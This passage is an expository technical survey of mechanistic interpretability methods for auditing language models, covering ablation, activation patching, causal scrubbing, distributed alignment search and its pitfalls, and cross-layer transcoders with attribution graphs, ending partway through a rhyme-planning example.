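# Interfaces that isolate computations inside neural networks for auditing

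## What it means to isolate a computation, and how that is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that determine how the network behaves, called weights or parameters, so the explanation of any behaviour lies in the arithmetic those numbers define. An auditor, meaning a person or program that checks a model for faults or hidden behaviour, can test the model from outside by giving it inputs and examining its outputs. Some researchers also want to give the auditor an interface, which is a defined place inside the network for reading or changing one computation. This requires isolating the computation, which means separating it well enough that an auditor can study, alter or remove it without disturbing the rest of the network. Researchers use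 a small family of tests to support claims that they have isolated a computation, but a description of the computation can pass several of them and still be wrong.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all the networks in this line of work are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. That vector begins the residual stream, a running vector at each token position which the network's layers read from and add to. Each layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head working at the end of a sentence can fetch something about a name near the beginning. The MLP layer works on each position separately, passing its vector through some thousands of simple units called neurons. In notation simplified from *Layer-wise Target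 Propagation* (2026), one layer does this to the stream X:

X′ = X + Attention(LN(X))

X″ = X′ + MLP(LN(X′))

LN is a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. One more step turns the logits into probabilities. The weights stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input.

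Both lines are additions. The final vector is therefore the sum of the parts' outputs, and, ignoring the last rescaling, each logit is also a sum with one term per part. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this fact to split a logit by layer, by head and by the earlier token that a head drew on. The parts are not fully separable, however, because the output of any part can influence every part downstream of it, as Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Removing a head removes its own term and also changes the terms of later parts that used its output.

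### Why single neurons make poor units

A single neuron often does not correspond to a single computation. Early work studied neurons one at a time, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in attention heads, and some evidence that representations spread over several layers.

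The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Superposition works as long as each feature is rarely active. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, its detector reads 1 and the other two detectors read −0.5, which a cutoff at zero discards. Errors arise when two of the features occur together. The first neuron responds to all three features, so setting it to zero erases the first and damages the other two.

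Whether neurons are suitable units is still unsettled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends them as the units of circuits, which are sets of connected parts proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. But Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks across several small models and found that the neurons involved changed from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers. So a few neurons may well account for one prediction without forming a part that an auditor could label once and reuse.

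### What an interface lets an auditor do

The idea of combining interpretability methods into interfaces predates large language models. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) proposed it for an image classifier, and acknowledged that grouping neurons into a number people can handle always loses information. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible actions into inspecting, steering and editing, and notes that most existing interfaces serve expert auditors.

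The useful actions for an audit are reading, editing and removing a computation. Reading means learning from the interface what the network has computed for a given input. Editing means changing that value, or the weights that produce it, and getting a predictable change in the output. Removing means deleting the computation while keeping a working model. Being able to do one of these does not guarantee being able to do another. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, may detect information that the network never uses, and editing that information would not change the output.

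Interfaces can be added to a trained network or built in from the start. To add one, researchers fit a description to the network or replace one of its parts with a more legible substitute. This works on models that people already use, but the description can be inaccurate. To build one in, researchers change the architecture or the training so that the network has separated parts. Training can still undermine the separation, and the network often performs worse. Sharkey and colleagues judged in early 2025 that many attempts to force activations to be interpretable had produced uncompetitive models in which superposition returned anyway.

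### Four questions

The same four questions apply to every interface, whichever way it came about.

1. Is the isolated part sufficient for the behaviour? Keep it, disable everything else, and see whether the behaviour survives.
2. Is it necessary? Disable it, keep everything else, and see whether the behaviour goes away.
3. What is in the remainder, that is, whatever contributes to the output but lies outside the isolated part?
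4. Does an edit do what its author intended and nothing else?

Researchers often score sufficiency and necessity with a single ratio. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as the lead of the right answer over a wrong one, and write M for the whole network, C for the network with only the circuit active, and ∅ for the network with everything disabled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* then defines, with averages over a dataset,

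faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit scores 1. If C is instead the network *without* the circuit, the same ratio gives what the paper calls completeness, which is ideally 0. The definition of faithfulness varies between papers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures it as the divergence between two sets of output probabilities, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Comparing faithfulness figures across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

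The parts of a network that are sufficient for a behaviour are mostly not the same as the parts that are necessary for it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found that circuits large enough to reproduce a behaviour were often sprawling, yet disabling the 20 top-ranked connections pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted components in a model of GPT-2's size. Eight were enough to produce a prediction with everything else at that position set to zero, removing 13 destroyed it, and 53 carried 90% of it. Eight random components were not enough for any of 115 predictions. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

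That leaves a large remainder, and an auditor cannot tell from its size alone whether to worry. Oskin gives a benign reading, in which three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the layer's input, applied whatever token comes next. The evidence from fitted dictionaries of features is more worrying. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 through such a dictionary with 16 million entries, its performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of its training compute. Much of the direction and size of the dictionaries' errors could also be predicted from the original activations, so the dictionaries may be missing something systematic.

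Li and Subramani report the most sobering result on the fourth question. Removing the attention heads and MLP layers in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The coarse circuits were mostly necessary for their own tasks, but largely because they were necessary for every task. Oskin cautions that any edit will take effect if it is applied strongly enough and will be harmless if it is applied weakly enough, so a report that measures only the effect or only the harm is worth little.

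### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a part means disabling it by replacing its output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as a constant average plus a variation that depends on the input; zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling ablation substitutes the output that the part produced on another, randomly chosen input.

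The choice can decide the result. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 named heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. With averages over ordinary text as the replacements, the right answer's lead fell from +1.13 to about −0.8, as if the named heads did nothing at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain how a replacement value can mislead. They pair each true statement with a false twin and place any replacement value v on a scale,

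λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is now the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is the twin's activation minus the original's. At λ = 1 nothing has changed, at 0 the neuron is neutral, and at −1 it has its twin's value. Suppose a neuron reads 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m is 4, Δ is −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2. The supposed deletion has overshot: it moves the neuron by 6, where swapping in the real false statement would move it by only 4.

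Ablation experiments can also go wrong in more mundane ways. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that neither a positive nor a null result can support a causal reading without three things: a check that the code removes what it is supposed to remove, a measure that still has room to change, and a comparison with similar heads on data not used to choose the head.

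Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and observes the output. In a standard example, the first input says that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". The second input might make Mary the giver. If copying one attention head's activation from the second run into the first moves the answer towards "John", that head carries information about who gave the drink. An interchange intervention is a patch of this kind that tests a stated hypothesis about a variable inside the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites two earlier findings that call for caution in interpreting a successful patch. A patch can change behaviour through a dormant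 pathway that the model was not using, and the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to the best layer for editing it.

### Parts that cancel and parts that stand in

Suppose three parts of a network add +4, +3 and −3 to a logit, for a total of 4. An auditor removes the second and third together, sees that the logit is still 4, and wrongly concludes that neither matters. Removing the second alone would have given 1, and removing the third alone would have given 7. The standard scores do not reveal the mistake. If the circuit is the first part alone, its faithfulness is (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1 and its completeness is (0 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0, which are both perfect scores. But the circuit accounts for the logit only while the two omitted parts cancel. If an input silences just one of them, the logit shifts by 3 and the circuit does not explain the change.

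Opposing terms are common in real networks. Across 18 models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin thinks these opposing contributions keep the network's workspace in order, and so divides by the net contribution when counting the parts that carry a prediction. By this measure, the first part in the example carries the whole prediction. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, which is more usual, gives it 4 out of 10. Because of this choice, one method counts dozens of components behind a prediction and another counts thousands. Neither count shows whether the cancellation will hold on the next input.

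Redundancy, the presence of a second route to the same output, also hides important parts. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help produce "Mary" in the sentence about the drink. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, note that removing all three changes the right name's original lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to counterfactual reasoning itself, which works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part when parts are measured one at a time in the intact network. They therefore measure each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them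 removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact network.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that ablation activates dormant backups. In their experiments, the compensating parts already opposed the main part before any ablation. The strength of this opposition varied linearly with the main part's signal, and ablation only removed the opposition. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested in four models, 68 responded linearly to the main part, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. In the GPT-2 example, seven of ten heads responded linearly, and all seven opposed the main part. If they are right, an auditor could look for compensation in the intact model, perhaps even in its weights, which predicted the rank order of these couplings fairly well. But their main evidence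 comes from one true-or-false task read at a single token, and Gong and colleagues' proof still allows for backups that no such search would find.

### Causal scrubbing

A more demanding test examines a whole explanation at once. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one such test. The researcher first writes down which part of the network computes which intermediate value and which parts are irrelevant. In one example, a small network's input includes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two results with an "or", and part C is irrelevant. If so, then on the input (5, 6, 7) the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since both first numbers exceed 3, and can replace C's with its activation on any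 input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis permits, choosing the substitutes at random. If the hypothesis is correct, these swaps should leave average performance unchanged.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that judges whether brackets balance. It scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is what remains after shuffling the labels. Two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and the full version recovered 72%. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so the full version faced a stricter test. For induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A predicts B after the next A, the textbook explanation recovered only 35%. Adding several pathways to the explanation raised the figure to 86%.

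The method can still accept a false hypothesis. An explanation that leaves out inhibitory parts may score too well, because those parts only hurt performance on the test data. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives artificial examples in which the swaps improved some answers and worsened others, leaving the average unchanged. Commenters suggested scoring explanations by the worst permitted swap instead of the average. Adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging removals, follows similar reasoning. Few explanations score well enough for this problem to matter. Even *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies networks trained to be easy to interpret, validates its circuits with mean ablation and acknowledges that they fall short of causal scrubbing's standard. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that the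 team gave up interpretability research because of the method's poor scores, and that researchers should show that techniques using model internals help with practical tasks.

### What isolation may leave out

The general objection to all such interfaces is that isolating a computation may discard the behaviour that matters. First, the network may be redundant, so an auditor can remove a fault and leave a second route that produces the same output. Second, the isolated part may leave a lot unexplained, and the behaviour may be in the unexplained part. Missing a rare behaviour barely lowers an average score. Third, a description that fits the test data may not fit new inputs.

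Direct evidence on the last of these is mixed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits that an automated method had found on one version of the Mary-and-John task and scored them on other versions. Each circuit kept 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit from two-person prompts scored 0.07 on its own prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people, but the drop proves little because the circuit already did poorly on its own prompts. A circuit from a variant labelled "letter" did as well on the two-person prompts (0.42) as on its own (0.40). Auditors face a harder problem, because they may not have any input that triggers the behaviour they are looking for, and causal scrubbing can build its swaps only from the available inputs.

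## Locating a symbolic variable in a trained network

Causal scrubbing tests a full account of which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, whereas causal abstraction can start with just a short algorithm that would solve the task. A researcher writes the algorithm first, then searches the network for a part that corresponds to one of its variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". If the search succeeds, the auditor can read and edit a variable whose meaning is already known.

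An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching changes to the two have matching effects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. The researcher also needs an alignment, which assigns each variable its own part of the network and leaves the rest unassigned.

### Swapping one variable between two runs

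The basic test is the interchange intervention. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate it with two-digit addition. Their algorithm adds the units digits, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if there is a ten to carry, and then adds the carry to the tens digits. To test whether some set of activations in a language model stores the carry, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, 17 + 25. The carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
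2. Run it on a source input, 30 + 47. The carry is 0.
3. Run it on 17 + 25 again with the carry forced to 0. The answer is now 32.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, but replace the candidate activations with the values they had on 30 + 47.
5. Check whether the network also answers 32.

The test is informative because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums. If the candidate activations were irrelevant, the network would still output 42, and if they contained all the information about the sum, it would output 77.

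Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; Z ← s) = A(b; V ← s)]

Here D is the set of input pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. N(b; Z ← s) is the network's output on b when its part Z takes the value it had on s, and A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when its variable V takes the value it had on s. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ. An IIA of 1 means the network and the algorithm agreed on every pair.

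### Learning where the variable lies

Since features can spread over many neurons, swapping individual neurons may fail even when the network computes the variable. Suppose two neurons store the variable as their sum and something unrelated as their difference. Their values are (3, 1) on the base input and (4, 4) on the source. Swapping only the first neuron gives (4, 1), whose sum of 5 matches neither run. Swapping both gives the right sum but also overwrites the difference. The correct swap takes the sum of 8 from the source and keeps the difference of 2 from the base, giving (5, 3).

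Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. Write h(b) and h(s) for the activation vectors on the two inputs, R for a rotation, and P for the operation that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. The patched vector is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h(b) + P R h(s)].

That is, DAS rotates both vectors, takes k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. In the example, k is 1 and R turns the axes by 45 degrees, so that one axis measures the sum. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only R, by gradient descent, to make the network more likely to give the output that the algorithm predicts after each swap.

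The original method requires the researcher to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns k. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still uses the original method, applying it to a Llama model, but learns only the k directions to be swapped instead of a full rotation.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS to study Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Earlier work of this kind had studied small networks trained for one task. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount fell within the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly, so they could not distinguish them by correct answers alone.

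| Algorithm | What its variables store | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same check, and whether the amount is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

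Swaps can distinguish these algorithms. Suppose, for example, that the range is $2.00 to $6.00, the base amount is $7.00 and the source amount is $1.00. The base amount passes the lower check and fails the upper one, while the source amount does the reverse, so the correct answer to both is "no". If the network stores the two checks separately, copying the upper check from the source into the base run makes both checks pass, and the answer becomes "yes". Copying the range changes nothing, because both inputs have the same range.

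The best alignments for the boundary checks were around layer 10, shortly after the model had read the amount, and later at the final token. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the activation vector. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", still gave a score of 0.83. On questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best IIA was 0.71, so the model may run the same checks on those questions and go wrong somewhere else.

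The researchers also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. The best alignment scored 0.69, barely more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and it scored zero on every transfer test. So the transfer tests are better evidence than the main scores.

These results are good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with each limit separately on prompts like these, but they do not rule out untested algorithms. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that another abstraction could also be correct even if this one scored perfectly, and that a failed search would not prove that a variable is absent.

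### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare ways of finding symbolic variables on the same models and inputs. In its causal-variable track, an entrant submits a location in the network, a reversible transformation of the activations there, and the transformed coordinates that supposedly hold the variable. MIB scores the entry with interchange interventions.

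Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with several simpler options. One swaps the whole activation vector. Another learns which individual neurons to swap, and another does the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a fitted dictionary of features. The results for Llama-3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over layers and sets of input pairs, include these:

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected dictionary features | Whole vector |
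|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a named city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a named city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its features. The dictionary features were no better than plain neurons. For the position of the right option, DAS reached 91% at the best layer, which is good evidence that the model computes the position before fetching the answer. For the carry, DAS reached at most 65% in Llama, and the scores for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

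In a competition later in 2025, one team raised some of these scores by adding non-linear functions to DAS during training (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The simpler variant of its method raised the continent score in Llama from 75 to 84 and the country score from 58 to 70. On the carry, it scored 53, one point below plain DAS.

MIB leaves out every example that the model answers wrongly. That makes sense for studying how a model succeeds at a task, but an auditor can learn little about the model's faults from a high MIB score.

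### How much a measured score supports

An IIA is an average over a sample, and researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the number looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of a well-defined quantity: the average agreement over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of swaps. The method then puts bounds around the estimate. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the simplest bound says that with probability 1 − δ the true average is within

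√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points either way. A researcher who wants to check the results after every test must replace δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which widens the margin to 9.5 points. A more elaborate bound, which takes account of how much the results vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

The choice of swaps can affect measured fidelity far more than the margin of error does. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and simplified it by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Because the simplified network was the same in both tests, a fidelity figure means little without the swap distribution.

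The bounds do not help with rare faults, because a fault that appears in one of every thousand tests changes the average by at most 0.1 points, well within either margin above. However, Asiaee's method lets an evaluator focus testing on suspected failures and then reweight the results so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution. In the experiments, this helped more with finding failures than with certifying high scores. Asiaee acknowledges that the method does not establish whether the chosen algorithm is the right description of the network.

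### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A swap can produce the predicted output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. On input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only unit 3 passes information from the input to the output. Unit 1 carries the input but cannot affect the output, and unit 2 is always zero, although it could affect the output if it were not.

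We now patch from input 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The two runs differ along this direction only because of unit 1, but the patch spreads the difference over both units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output that patching unit 3 would produce. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the signal, although deleting both from the unpatched network does not change its output.

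In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer passes 3,072 hidden activations through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the variable that records which name comes first in the Mary-and-John sentences. They searched both an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and the residual stream at the same depth.

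In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, but patching all the layer's hidden activations together increased the lead by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the output shrank the reduction to 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on information that the layer normally discards. Patching the direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after a similar check, as expected of a real variable.

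Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, compared with 70% for the residual stream, so by the standard of IIA the search had failed. They also show that the measure based on the lead can mislead, because it falls by half if the right name's probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts, each too weak to change the answer alone, can change it together. Networks often spread a computation over many parts, so this defence has some merit.

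Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that the check for an illusion would reject unit 3 in the small network. They remove the part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output, and patching along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, gives 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, so the check cannot distinguish the two in a network with a single output. In GPT-2, the check did separate the two locations clearly.

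Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing about another experiment, on factual recall. In that experiment, the search learned a direction from one pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only copy the source's answer, so they recommend testing on new examples with a less trivial algorithm.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the more neutral term "hidden pathways" for parts that are inactive on natural inputs and become active under an intervention. It acknowledges that some are harmless. An auditor who only wants to change the output may not mind using one, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answer, or who plans to remove that mechanism, because the model doesn't use the pathway on natural inputs.

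### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS permits only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. A researcher could use any reversible function to translate the activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it, given four further assumptions:

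- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- No layer maps two different inputs to the same activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the function can act as a lookup table. Every input leaves distinct activations, so the function can identify the input from them. It can then turn the swapped vector into one that produces the output the algorithm predicts, since every output is reachable. An adding network that never computes a carry could therefore pass the carry test, because the function itself would change 42 to 32.

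The proof shows only that such a function exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used the Mary-and-John task and the Pythia models, a family of small language models with saved copies from throughout training. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. The IIA roughly followed the model's ability at the task when they used a rotation. It was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including before training began, when they replaced the rotation with an eight-layer reversible network. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only at around step 3,000, so an IIA of nearly 100% did not show whether the model could do the task.

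In a small network that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, rotations found the variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear functions did well in all three layers, so their success gave no information about where the variables were. However, they stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that simply copied the first item, apparently because the trained function was too small. In practice, then, the danger is greater with more powerful functions.

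### Assumptions that restore meaning

Limiting the search to rotations prevents the lookup-table solution, but it assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. The available evidence mostly supports this assumption for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. But a search limited to rotations would probably miss such a variable in a language model, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it looks. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear features, but say their own results do not formally justify this preference. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,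 so they too may partly learn the task.

Testing an alignment on new kinds of input gives more protection against false results. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear alignment failed. The Alpaca alignments held for new price ranges and new answer words, while the alignment from the random network did not. Arad and colleagues ask for further such controls before anyone credits the competition's non-linear gains to the models, because the added functions may have learned the variables themselves.

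Neither precaution rules out a dormant pathway, which could work just as reliably on new inputs. To rule one out, a researcher needs evidence about the unpatched network, such as whether replacing the whole component has an effect and whether the patched activations resemble natural ones. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to search than the inside of an MLP layer, partly because everything sent between layers must pass through it.

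These methods require someone to have already written the right algorithm. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can write it down and test for it, but can't use the methods to look for a fault that nobody has thought of, because there would be no algorithm to align with the network.

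## Substituting sparse features for a model's MLP layers

An auditor with no particular algorithm in mind needs a method that can find computations nobody has predicted. One option is to fit a large set of features to a network's activations, without deciding in advance what any of them means, and then examine which features are active on a prompt and how they affect each other. In 2025, Anthropic replaced all the MLP layers in a language model with such features. The auditor then studies a substitute model that is easier to follow than the original but may not work the same way.

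### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector. Its encoder turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input. Each number is the activation of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. If superposition makes neurons respond to unrelated properties, a longer list with few active entries may give each property its own entry.

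An autoencoder shows what the activations contain at one point, but not how a layer computed them. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the layer's input, z is the list of feature activations, ĥ is the predicted output, and f sets low values to zero. Training determines the W and b terms. Since a transcoder does the whole job of the layer, researchers can remove the layer and run the transcoder instead.

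Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

Here a(ℓ′) is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ′. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

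Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, summed over layers. The sparsity term penalizes each active feature, where aᵢ is the feature's activation and wᵢ is its output weights for all layers taken together. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active and much less on how strongly. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

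The researchers trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The Haiku transcoder had a higher error, 21.7%, even with 30 million features and 235 active at each token.

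### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because the researchers kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for an audit. Its errors also compound, since each layer receives slightly wrong output from the layers before it.

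Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier position) and the factors used in its rescaling steps.
2. Compute the transcoder's features from the original's activations.
3. At every layer and position, add an error node, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one.
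4. Hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.

The corrected version is constructed to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. A source feature s with activation a_s and a connection of strength w to feature t contributes a_s × w to t. The total input to t, before any cutoff, is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph draws the contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. Suppose a feature's input of 10 consists of 6 from an earlier feature, 2 from a token and 2 from an error node. The auditor can trace the input back to the earlier feature and the token, but the error node has no incoming arrows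 and no interpretation.

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand, which is slow and loses more information.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit", which fed later features that raised the logit for "rabbit". The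 same "rabbit" features appeared in the graph for "like", in the middle of the line.

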